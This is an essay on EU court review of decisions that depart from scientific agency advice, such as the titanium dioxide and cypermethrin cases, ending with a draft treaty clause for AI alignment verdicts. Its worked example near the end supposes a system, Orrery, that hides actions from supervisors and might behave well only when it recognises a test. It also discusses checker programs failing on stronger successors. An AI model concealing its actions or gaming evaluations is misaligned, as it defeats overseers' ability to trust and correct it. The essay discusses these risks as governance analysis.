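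Courts are much stricter about explanations than about substance. Judges can raise a lack of reasons even if the applicant did not. To prove a manifest error, the applicant has to show that the institution's conclusion was implausible, not just that another expert would have decided differently. An applicant who argues that the reasons are unconvincing is attacking the substance and should say so, because otherwise the court will answer that the institution did give reasons.

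Judges must also give reasons. The *Monthly Case Law Digest* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) records that the Court of Justice faulted the General Court in the cypermethrin case for not explaining why the member state's view of the test batches should prevail over EFSA's, and for distorting some of the evidence.

A challenge based only on the precautionary principle can fail because the principle does not always require an institution to act. Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024), a law firm's note on the General Court's cypermethrin judgment, reports that the principle may justify a restrictive measure but does not always oblige an institution to adopt one. The Court of Justice later made such challenges easier for pesticides by requiring the Commission to have proof before it departs from a critical area of concern. Where the law has no such rule, a challenger needs to show that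 the institution broke a specific requirement.

A challenger can also win without disputing the science. In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides and another insecticide, fipronil, to protect bees. In 2018 the General Court upheld the neonicotinoid restrictions but annulled those on fipronil, made by BASF, because the Commission had not adequately assessed the impact of its measures, according to TRT World's *EU court upholds insecticide ban to protect bees*.

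### Titanium dioxide, where the agency's opinion was flawed

An institution can lose even if it follows its agency. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paints, medicines, food and toys. In 2016 the French food and environmental safety agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. In 2017 ECHA's risk assessment committee supported the milder classification of "suspected" carcinogen. The Commission adopted that classification in 2019 for powders containing at least 1% of particles no wider than 10 micrometres. Manufacturers, importers, users and suppliers sued.

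The committee had relied heavily on one experiment, the Heinrich study, in which rats that breathed titanium dioxide powder developed lung tumours. Cells called macrophages clear dust from the lungs by swallowing particles and carrying them away. If they take in too much, they stop clearing the lungs, and the remaining dust causes inflammation and eventually tumours. Many otherwise harmless dusts might have the same effect. The committee therefore had to decide whether the rats' lungs were so overloaded that the tumours proved little about titanium dioxide itself.

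The overload depends on how much space the dust takes up, which is its mass divided by its density. The committee used the density of solid titanium dioxide particles. But very small particles clump together, and the gaps between them make a clump less dense than the solid. If the clumps were half as dense, for example, the same mass of dust would fill twice the space, and the overload would be twice what the committee had calculated.

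In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification. Chambers' *Titanium dioxide* explains that the court found a manifest error in the committee's treatment of the study, and that the Commission had made the same error by relying on the committee's opinion. France and the Commission appealed.

The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025 but corrected the General Court's reasoning. According to the press release *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the General Court had overstepped its role by deciding for itself whether the density value was appropriate, a question that required a scientific assessment. The annulment still stood because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the study.

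The General Court had also held that the pigment did not meet the classification rules' requirement that a substance cause cancer through an "intrinsic property", because the tumours came from the accumulation of dust. The Court of Justice did not rule on this, since the first error was enough to decide the case. It remains unclear whether the EU can classify a substance as carcinogenic if the danger comes from the size and quantity of its particles. ECHA's committee could study the clumping and reach the same result, but the Commission would then still face this argument.

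Officials who agree with an opinion should therefore still check that it is complete, consistent and relevant, as *Pfizer* requires when they disagree. The most useful check is to list the objections companies or campaigners raised during consultation and see whether the opinion answers each one. If it does not, the Commission can send the question back to the agency, which takes much less time than six years of litigation.

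### Whether judges can review science

Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta had recommended the opposite outcome in February 2025. In her view, the General Court had annulled the classification because it disagreed with how the scientists had assessed the factors, rather than because they had left one out. Mayer Brown (2025), the law firm that represented a titanium dioxide trade association in the appeals, called her opinion controversial and said that it would have drastically reduced the scope of judicial review. The firm reads the judgment as confirming that factual complexity does not prevent review. It has an interest in a broad reading because its client won, and the Court of Justice did criticise the General Court for deciding a scientific question.

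The court distinguishes between asking whether the scientists considered a factor and deciding what they should have concluded about it. This is sensible, but harder to apply than it sounds. To find that the committee left out a *relevant* factor, a judge must first decide that clumping matters to the calculation, which is itself a modest scientific judgement. An applicant with good lawyers can present almost any disagreement as an omission by finding a consideration the committee did not discuss.

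The distinction works best when nobody seriously disputes that the factor exists and could change the result. Fine titanium dioxide particles were known to clump, and a judge can see with basic arithmetic why that affects an estimate of volume. If toxicologists disagreed about whether clumps survive in the lung, the judge would have much less reason to fault the committee for taking one side.

There is a good argument against courts reassessing scientific studies. Judges hear each dispute once, on papers the parties selected, and a manufacturer can usually pay for more expert evidence than a campaign group, so reassessment would give an advantage to whoever could afford to contest the studies. But if judges refused to examine scientific reasoning at all, an institution could satisfy the Pfizer test with any text that looked technical enough. The cypermethrin judgment, four months after the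 titanium dioxide one, suggests that useful review seldom needs scientific expertise. The judges asked what proof the Commission had that farmers could reduce spray drift by the required amount, and the file contained none.

The other successful challenges in this field were similar. The Commission had relied on a ban that the law did not let it consider (*Lilly*), skipped a second committee vote (Amflora), and failed to assess the impact of a restriction (fipronil). Someone challenging an override will probably do better by searching the file for a missing step or document than by hiring a scientist to argue that the agency was right.

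### Interim relief

Suing does not suspend a decision, but an applicant that cannot wait for judgment can ask the president of the court for interim relief. It must show that its case is at least arguable and that it will otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage. The president then weighs its interests against the others at stake.

Pfizer and Alpharma asked for the feed antibiotic ban to be suspended. The president of the Court of First Instance refused both requests on 30 June 1999, the day before the ban took full effect in every member state. The press release *Orders of the President of the Court of First Instance* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 1999) gives his reasons. The dispute over when authorities may act as a precaution needed a more thorough examination than urgent proceedings allowed. To establish urgency, the companies had to show that the ban could endanger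 their existence or irreparably damage their market shares. They could still sell the antibiotics outside the Community, and they had not shown that Pfizer's factory at Rixensart in Belgium or Alpharma's plant in Oslo would close. The president also compared the lost sales with each company's turnover and noted that the Council was due to re-examine the ban before the end of 2000.

He added that protecting public health must take precedence over economic considerations. It was not impossible that resistant bacteria passed from animals to people, and the consequences would be very serious if they did.

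Pfizer appealed and lost. In *Pfizer Animal Health SA and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 1999), the President of the Court of Justice held that the damage must threaten the party asking for suspension, and that supporting parties could not add their own losses.

The urgency test is especially hard for large companies to meet, since a firm with many products will rarely collapse from losing one. Suspensions were rare in any case. In 1999 the Court of First Instance dealt with 37 applications for interim relief on all subjects and suspended a measure in three, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2008).

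France got the relaxed scrapie rules suspended in a case where concern for public health favoured the applicant. Companies can succeed too, as DuPont did when it obtained a suspension of the restrictions on its fungicide flusilazole. Environmental groups are in the weakest position, because only someone who has challenged a measure in court may ask for its suspension. After internal review, a group challenges the institution's refusal to reconsider the approval, not the approval itself, and suspending that refusal would not take a pesticide off the market.

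### What happens after annulment

An annulled act is void from the beginning. The court can keep some of the act's effects in place for a time, which makes sense if ending them at once would do harm, for example to patients who depend on a medicine whose authorisation had a procedural defect. The institution must comply with the judgment and, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, fill any legal vacuum that the annulment creates.

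A final ruling can take effect immediately. After the titanium dioxide ruling, the classification was invalid and the labelling requirements no longer applied (eco-INSTITUT, 2025). The requirements had been in force since 1 October 2021, according to BKV's *Titanium dioxide classified as non-carcinogenic*, so they lasted almost four years. They stayed in force for two years and eight months after the General Court ruled against the classification, because an annulled EU regulation still applies until any appeal is over.

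An institution that loses on its reasons may be able to adopt the same decision again with better ones. The clearest recent example is a cartel case in which contradictory reasons caused the Commission years of extra work. In 2010 the Commission found that airlines had coordinated their surcharges on air freight, and the General Court annulled that decision because its statement of reasons was contradictory. The Commission adopted a new decision in March 2017, found the same infringement and fined the airlines again. The Court of Justice has since rejected all but one of the airlines' appeals, and partly upheld the other because of how the General Court had calculated a fine.

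Annulment can also come too late to matter. On 19 November 2025 the General Court ruled in *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (General Court of the European Union, 2025) on a temporary extension of glyphosate's approval, which the Commission had granted because the renewal procedure was late. The same day the court decided PAN Europe's similar case over the fungicide dimoxystrobin, *Judgment of the General Court of 19 November 2025* (General Court of the European Union, 2026). The challengers won both cases because the Commission had not sufficiently justified the extensions. But the Commission had already renewed glyphosate's approval in 2023, until 2033.

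In its July 2026 reply on cypermethrin, the European Commission accepted that, on the information available in 2021, PAN Europe's request was well founded on all four points the court had upheld, but it left the approval in place. An institution can thus concede that it had no adequate basis for a decision without withdrawing the decision.

### Has overriding been costly?

The table covers the overrides that led to a final judgment, with titanium dioxide added for comparison. The years run from the disputed decision to the final judgment.

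| Product | What the institution did | Result in court | Years | Position in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optiflex 640, milk hormone | Refused to list it despite a favourable opinion | Commission lost | About 2 | Off the market |
| British beef | Banned exports, going beyond its scientists' advice | Commission won | About 2 | Exports banned |
| Virginiamycin | Withdrew it, although SCAN saw no immediate risk | Council won | 3.7 | Off the EU market from July 1999 at the latest |
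| Bacitracin zinc | Withdrew it without an opinion on the substance | Council won | 3.7 | Off the EU market from July 1999 at the latest |
| Glucose health claims | Refused them despite a favourable opinion | Commission won | 2.4 | Tablets on sale without the claims |
| Sheep and goats from flocks with scrapie | Relaxed the rules although EFSA could not rule out a danger | Commission won | 5 to 6 | Relaxation suspended until the General Court's judgment |
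| Cypermethrin | Renewed it despite four critical areas of concern | Commission lost on four points | 4.1 | On the market |
| Titanium dioxide powder | Followed ECHA's committee | Commission lost | 5.8 | On the market, with warnings from October 2021 |

The institutions won five of the seven override cases. They won four of the five in which they were stricter than the advice or acted without any, and one of the two in which they were more permissive. Two cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is consistent with who bore the burden of proof, which was the Commission for cypermethrin and the challenger in most of the other cases.

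The length of these cases matters more than the institutions' win-loss record. The median case took 3.7 years to reach a final judgment, and the institution's decision applied throughout in every case except the scrapie one. Even the two cases the institutions lost did little to undo the effects of their decisions. Lilly won its case over Optiflex, but a separate ban still kept the hormone off the market. Cypermethrin stayed on sale, and more than half of its renewed approval period had passed before the court ruled.

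An institution that loses normally pays the winner's legal costs, after its officials have spent years defending the case. The precedent may do more damage. The Court of Justice held that proving the absence of long-term toxicity requires specific tests, which must take account of how a pesticide's ingredients interact. PAN Europe says nobody has ever carried out such a test on a complete product. If the group is right, the Commission's defence of one insecticide has led to a new requirement for every other pesticide, and manufacturers will pay much of the cost.

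Damages have cost the institutions little, since the Court of Justice overturned the one award among these disputes, in the progesterone case.

These cases are a poor sample of all overrides, because each needed someone willing and able to sue, and lawyers remember the cases that settled a point of law. In 2005, an approval that breached the Pfizer test but harmed only wild insects would probably not have led to a judgment, because no environmental group could have brought the case.

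### How often institutions follow their agencies

Court records show the risk an institution runs after it has overridden an opinion, but not how many officials considered an override and abandoned the idea. It would help to know how often the Commission departs from EFSA, EMA or ECHA.

On imported GM food and feed, the Commission has consistently sided with EFSA. At least three different explanations fit this record.

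Officials may defer to the agency because they trust it or because, like the Commission in the microscope case, they have no other source of information. They may also fear losing in court, though the table only moderately supports that fear. The effort of writing a scientific rebuttal may deter them more than the risk of losing.

The third explanation is that the disagreement occurs before the final opinion or leads to a new one. The Commission chooses the questions and can ask again, as it did with EFSA about cypermethrin, maize 1507 and the Amflora potato. It may ask again to get missing evidence or to get a more convenient answer, and the final opinion looks the same in both cases.

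A count would also depend heavily on what counts as a departure. Four decisions described earlier illustrate the problem:

- For glucose, the Commission accepted EFSA's science in full and refused the claims.
- For cypermethrin, it adopted EFSA's exposure limit and approved a substance about which EFSA had serious concerns.
- For chromium VI in leather, it accepted the committees' wider restriction and changed one exemption.
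- For maize 1507, it received several favourable opinions and never took a final decision.

There were no departures if the term means openly disputing the agency's scientific findings, and two (glucose and cypermethrin) if it means reaching a different result. Counting any change to what the agency proposed makes three, and also counting a failure to decide makes four. A researcher could therefore report a departure rate from 0% to 100% for the same files, depending on the definition.

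Even a well-defined override rate would not show whether the duty to give reasons was working. If the Commission followed 99 opinions out of 100, the duty might have prevented bad overrides, it might have discouraged good ones, such as a precautionary ban that an overworked official had no time to justify, or the opinions might have been sound and uncontroversial. To find out which, a researcher would have to compare draft opinions with final ones, read the Commission's questions to the agency, and ask officials which overrides they had considered and dropped. It would also help to compare the same agency's opinions under two laws, one with a strict duty to explain and one without, provided the products were similarly controversial.

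## Writing such a duty for verdicts on AI alignment

A duty to explain overrides could also apply to artificial intelligence if a technical body issued alignment verdicts, which are judgments of whether AI systems reliably do what their developers and overseers intend. Suppose an international agency found that one of the most advanced ("frontier") systems was not aligned well enough to scale further, meaning that nobody should yet train a larger successor, but some governments wanted to let the developer go ahead anyway. No such agency exists. The closest existing body is a panel of experts that advises the European Commission under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

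### Alerts from the AI Act's scientific panel

The panel deals with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission announced the panel's 60 independent members on 1 June 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The members first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

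Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. Under the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a simple majority of the members, 31 out of 60, must vote for the alert, and the alert must give reasons.

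The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to take measures. If it decides not to, it "shall close" the panel's alert, and the regulation does not require it to explain why to the panel or the public. The regulation does require the AI Office to state its reasons when it refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help, or the panel's request for a company's documents.

The two-week limit starts only once the AI Office has a complete alert. The AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. The office could therefore avoid deciding by continuing to ask, much as the Commission kept asking EFSA about maize 1507.

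The treaty's general duty to state reasons probably does not fill the gap. It covers legal acts, and the Commission could argue that closing an alert is not one because it changes nobody's legal position. An action for failure to act would also be difficult, because under Article 90, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but does not have to. The regulation gives the panel no right to sue. A member state would have the best chance, but it would still need an act to challenge. The Charter right to good administration might still persuade a court to demand reasons. No court appears to have considered the question.

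The public might not learn that the panel had raised an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but this requirement does not mention alerts. It also does not apply where publication would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union".

The Commission could repair most of this without a new law, because the rules on handling alerts are in its own implementing regulation. It would need to put an amendment to a committee of national officials, and one sentence would be enough:

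> If the AI Office closes a qualified alert without launching a measure, it shall publish the alert, subject to the protection of confidential information, and a statement of reasons. The statement shall answer each finding at a scientific level at least equal to that of the alert.

### The Commission's powers over a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and request measures such as reducing a serious risk or restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model (Articles 91 to 93). According to the Future of Life Institute, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information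 on 29 August, some of them about safety and security.

Evaluators can get very good access to a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and all the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs showing what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

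The duty to explain is uneven here as well. If the Commission restricts a model, it must give the provider its reasons. If it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine and then drops them, it must close them with a decision that also states reasons. When the proceedings began with a complaint from a company that builds its own products on the model, that company can comment before the Commission closes them. The scientific panel has no right to comment before the AI Office closes an alert the panel raised.

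None of these powers clearly covers the decision to scale up a model. The Future of Life Institute explains that the Act applies only to providers that place their models on the EU market. The Commission can keep a model off that market, but the Act gives it no express power to stop a company in California from training a larger one.

Developers also have their own rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The sentence that lets the leaders reject a recommendation does not require them to give reasons. When OpenAI issued this version in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. In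 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but by August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points to a stronger constraint in OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which require directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. This resembles the *Pfizer* rule that the Council's reasons had to rest on protecting health alone. But a company that enforces its own rule decides for itself whether it has complied, and the rule does not bind its competitors.

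### Who could overrule the technical body in a treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that addresses the question directly. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

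A technical body would monitor the permitted runs. If a system showed worrying abilities or behaviour, the body could order the developer to pause until it considered the run safe. An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would supervise the body, and either country alone could veto any of the body's decisions. Article III, which creates the veto, does not require a country to give reasons for using it. The United States could therefore lift a pause on an American company's training run. China's main response under the training rules would be to have its inspectors refuse approval for the next run.

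The votes are much harder to win in the other direction, because anything the Executive Council wants to start needs consensus. The head of the technical body can tighten the computing limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. A member that disliked the tighter limit could therefore end it just by withholding consent for a month.

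Scher and colleagues wanted a body that could act quickly, and they argue that the arrangement reflects political reality, since no agreement would work without both countries. That is a good reason to let each country veto the other's plans to scale, but a poor reason to let either exempt itself. A small change would separate these powers by keeping the technical body's order in force unless both countries agreed to lift it. Similarly, World Trade Organization panel reports take effect unless a party appeals or all members agree to reject them.

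An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), argues for restricting the most powerful systems until "experts and policymakers" are confident that developers can build them safely. A treaty needs a rule for cases where the policymakers are confident but the experts are not.

### A draft clause

The clause below assumes a treaty with 30 parties, an Agency of technical experts, an Assembly in which each party has one vote, and a Tribunal.

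> 1. No party shall allow anyone to scale a frontier AI system until the Agency has published a favourable verdict on it or the Assembly has authorised scaling under paragraph 3.
>
> 2. The Agency shall publish its verdict within 90 days of receiving full access to the system. The verdict shall set out each finding, the evidence for it and any dissenting views.
>
> 3. The Assembly may authorise scaling despite a negative verdict, by a vote of two thirds of all the parties, including the United States and China. It shall vote between 14 and 45 days after the Agency publishes the verdict. If it does not authorise scaling in that time, the verdict stands.
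>
> 4. An authorisation shall answer each finding. To dispute a finding, the Assembly shall rely on evidence of at least the same scientific level, which the Agency has had 14 days to examine. If it accepts a finding, it shall show that specified safeguards remove the danger in practice, or that stopping would create a greater danger to the public. It may not rely on any other reason.
>
> 5. Each party shall publish its reasons when it votes or abstains. A vote in favour without reasons does not count.
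>
> 6. A party, the developer or a recognised research or public-interest organisation may challenge a verdict or an authorisation before the Tribunal within 30 days. The Tribunal shall rule within 90 days. Nobody may scale the system until the 30 days have passed without a challenge or the Tribunal has ruled.
>
> 7. The Agency or a party may withhold evidence from publication if releasing it would create a serious danger or reveal protected secrets. It shall publish a summary and give the full evidence to the Tribunal and to cleared experts whom the other parties name.

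The Agency publishes its findings before any government votes, so that the public knows what a government is voting against. Early publication also leaves governments less time to persuade the Agency to soften them, though they could still try during drafting.

Under paragraph 3, scaling stops if the parties cannot agree on an AI system, so the governments that want to take the risk have to assemble a majority. This reverses the position on GM crops, where a deadlock leaves the Commission free to approve the product. The drawback is that 11 of the 30 parties can block an authorisation, even one backed by sound evidence.

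Paragraph 5 requires governments to explain their votes and abstentions, which the EU's committee rules do not. Small states do not need their own laboratories to comply. A government that abstains can write that it lacks the expertise to judge. Only a government that disputes a finding needs evidence, and it can adopt another country's. The Assembly also needs one common statement under paragraph 4, because twenty governments might favour scaling for contradictory reasons.

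Judges will need some way to compare scientific levels, which *Pfizer* left vague. The rival testers should have had at least as much access to the system as the Agency had, and should report the tests the system failed as well as those it passed. They should also be independent of the developer. The Commission's 2026 rules are a starting point for judging independence, since they require it to consider any contracts between an expert and a provider over at least the previous 12 months.

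The limits on valid reasons also follow *Pfizer*. A government may not cite economic benefit as a reason to authorise scaling, but it may argue that a worse-aligned rival system is about to appear outside the treaty. Excluding that argument would make the rule simpler, but no major power would then sign the treaty.

The definition of "scaling" should cover new training methods as well as larger training runs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. If a ban limited only computing power, a developer could therefore train a much more capable successor a year later with the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues also restrict methods, using a list of approved ones.

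### Testing the draft

In a hypothetical case, the Agency gives an AI system called Orrery 2,000 simulated office tasks. In 40 of them (2%), Orrery hides something it has done from its supervisors. The Agency finds that Orrery is not aligned enough to scale.

In an open override, several governments propose to authorise scaling because the developer has retrained Orrery and it has passed 100 new tests without hiding anything. This evidence is weaker than the Agency's, because a system that still misbehaved 2% of the time would pass 100 tests in a row about 13% of the time. With 500 clean tests, that chance would fall to about one in 24,000, and the Assembly would have a serious case. The Assembly would still need to show that Orrery could not tell the tests from real work, because a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass any number of them.

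The governments might instead accept the finding and rely on a safeguard, such as a second program that checks Orrery's actions. As with the spray drift in the cypermethrin case, they would have to prove that the safeguard works in practice. But unlike a pesticide, the system being authorised does not exist yet. The Agency tested Orrery, while the Assembly is deciding about its successor, and a checker that works on Orrery may fail on a more capable system. Scher and colleagues observe that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before its developer trains it. Paragraph 4 should therefore say that authorisation must proceed in steps, with the developer stopping at set points during training so that the Agency can test the safeguard again.

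Suppose the vote is deadlocked, with seventeen parties voting to authorise scaling, six voting against and seven abstaining. The supporters have 74% of the votes cast but only 57% of the parties, so the verdict stands. The seven abstaining governments have decided the outcome, but they have to explain why they abstained. If four of them write that 45 days was too short to study the new tests, the developer knows to return with the same evidence and ask for another vote. The draft needs a procedure for this, perhaps one that allows a second vote after 60 days if someone submits new evidence.

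Paragraph 5 can also change a result. If 21 parties vote in favour but two of them publish no reasons, only 19 votes count and the authorisation fails by one.

Delay works differently here than it did for maize 1507, because a government that wants to scale gains nothing by putting off the vote. Withholding access to the system to avoid a verdict would not help it either, because paragraph 1 prohibits scaling until a verdict exists. The developer is the most likely to suffer from delay. An Agency that kept asking for "full access" could stop a safe system for years without writing down a reason, as the Commission did to Pioneer. The draft should therefore require the Agency to list everything it needs within 14 days of the developer's application, and let the developer go to the Tribunal if the 90 days pass without a verdict.

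The draft also does nothing about delay. Orrery may already be in use in thousands of offices, and a verdict on scaling would not remove it, just as cypermethrin stayed in use. Withdrawing a system would need a separate rule, and probably a different threshold, because people would by then depend on it.

### No settled tests

Toxicologists have standard studies, agreed doses and decades of experience with them, and alignment researchers have nothing comparable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that safety evaluations involve decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that providers make these decisions partly by their own criteria. If experts cannot agree on what a good test is, a court can hardly judge whether two pieces of evidence are on the same scientific level. A government could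 always find a qualified researcher who disagreed with the Agency, and the Agency could block a harmless system based on a fashionable theory.

This is the most serious objection, and it is partly right. But the science in *Pfizer* was unsettled too, and the court could still check whether the Council had addressed what SCAN found. The duty should work reasonably well for a specific finding, such as Orrery's 40 concealed actions, because a critic can repeat the test or explain what was wrong with it, but it will work badly for a verdict that a system "may be deceptive". The Agency would strengthen its position by publishing its criteria in advance, as EFSA does for critical areas of concern, and by keeping to findings that others can check.

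### Developers with more staff than the agency

A developer knows its system better than any outsider and can run thousands of tests in the time the Agency needs for a hundred. It could also use its own AI to write rebuttals faster than the Agency's staff could read them. A friendly government would then attach the developer's paper to its vote and claim that the paper was of a higher scientific level than the verdict. The EU already has a similar problem. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a study by the group Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

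Access to the models would help the Agency more than a larger staff. An evaluator with a model's weights and an employee's permissions can check a developer's claim without repeating all the developer's work, and Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. The requirement of independent testers in effect stops a government from relying only on the developer's own paper. The treaty could also require developers to pay a fee for the Agency's work, and limit how much material each side may file. But the Agency would have to compete for researchers with companies that can pay them far more, and if it employs weaker scientists, it will be easy to produce opposing evidence as strong as its verdicts.

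### Secret evidence

Some evidence would be dangerous to publish. A full account of how Orrery hid its actions could help someone build a system that hides them better, and a developer that knew the test questions could train its system to pass them. Governments would also withhold intelligence about rival countries, especially if they argued that stopping was the greater danger. The duty to give reasons would achieve little if the important reasons were kept secret.

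The Commission's 2026 rules partly address this by letting a company that faces a fine send a limited number of outside lawyers and technical experts to read the unredacted documents, if they promise not to disclose them. Paragraph 7 borrows this idea. The Agency can publish the type of test, the number of runs and the failure rate while keeping the individual tasks secret. The Tribunal must read the sealed evidence itself, which the General Court failed to do in the cypermethrin case.

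Intelligence reports are harder to handle because a government may refuse to show its sources even to cleared experts from friendly countries, and certainly to Chinese or American ones. The Tribunal should disregard evidence it cannot see. Governments would sometimes lose when they were right, but without this rule any government could win by classifying its evidence.

### Great powers and courts

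The Commission obeys the EU's judges because the whole EU legal order depends on its compliance. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China rejected a 2016 tribunal ruling on the South China Sea. If a new tribunal found either country's statement of reasons inadequate, that country would be unlikely to stop a project it considered vital.

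Written reasons may still be useful to the other great power, which has inspectors, satellites and the ability to retaliate. If Washington published its answer to each of the Agency's findings, Beijing's scientists could judge whether it had a real case or an excuse, and Beijing could respond accordingly. Scher and colleagues rely on this kind of mutual checking, with diplomatic pressure and sanctions as the first response to violations. National courts could also help if each party passed a law allowing its own citizens to sue for the publication of missing reasons. It is ordinary for an American judge to order an American agency to release a document. But neither route supplies a neutral judge of whether the reasons meet the required scientific level, so between the great powers that part of the duty would be closer to a convention than a rule.

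### Slow courts and fast models

The EU's override cases took a median of 3.7 years to reach a final judgment. In that time a developer might replace its best model several times, so the judges would be ruling on a system nobody uses. Suspending scaling during the case would avoid that problem, but any well-funded opponent could then halt a developer for years by suing, while developers outside the treaty carried on.

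Under the draft, the longest path from full access to a judgment is 255 days. That is long for this industry, but tolerable for a system that has just failed a safety assessment. A tribunal can meet a 90-day limit only if it keeps to the questions that judges handled well in the cypermethrin case, such as whether the file contains any proof that a safeguard works, and does not hold a full trial of the science. Some bad overrides would survive this review. The Tribunal should also be able to reject hopeless challenges within a week or two, so that nobody can sue just to gain three months.

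### Leaders who gain by overruling experts

Some leaders would enjoy the public override that the duty is supposed to make embarrassing. A president might become more popular by telling voters that foreign scientists wanted to hand the future to a rival country, and the Agency's published verdict would give the president something to attack. Europe's record supports this worry, since many governments have kept GM crops that EFSA found safe out of their fields, presumably without much fear of their voters. The Pfizer test mainly restrains unelected officials, who do not campaign for votes.

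The draft therefore relies more on the voting rule than on embarrassment. A popular leader still needs the support of 19 other governments, and scaling stays suspended while the Tribunal considers a challenge. A leader might also find it more awkward to have to write "we accept that the system concealed its actions in 2% of tests" than to attack experts in general.

The leader could leave the treaty, so the rules on withdrawal matter as much as the clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a country that withdraws to give three months' notice and to give reasons, by describing the extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave its reasons in 1993, suspended its withdrawal, left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty could require a longer notice period and, during that period, keep the ban on scaling in force for any system with a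 negative verdict. That would give the other parties time to respond, though a government determined to proceed could ignore the notice period too.
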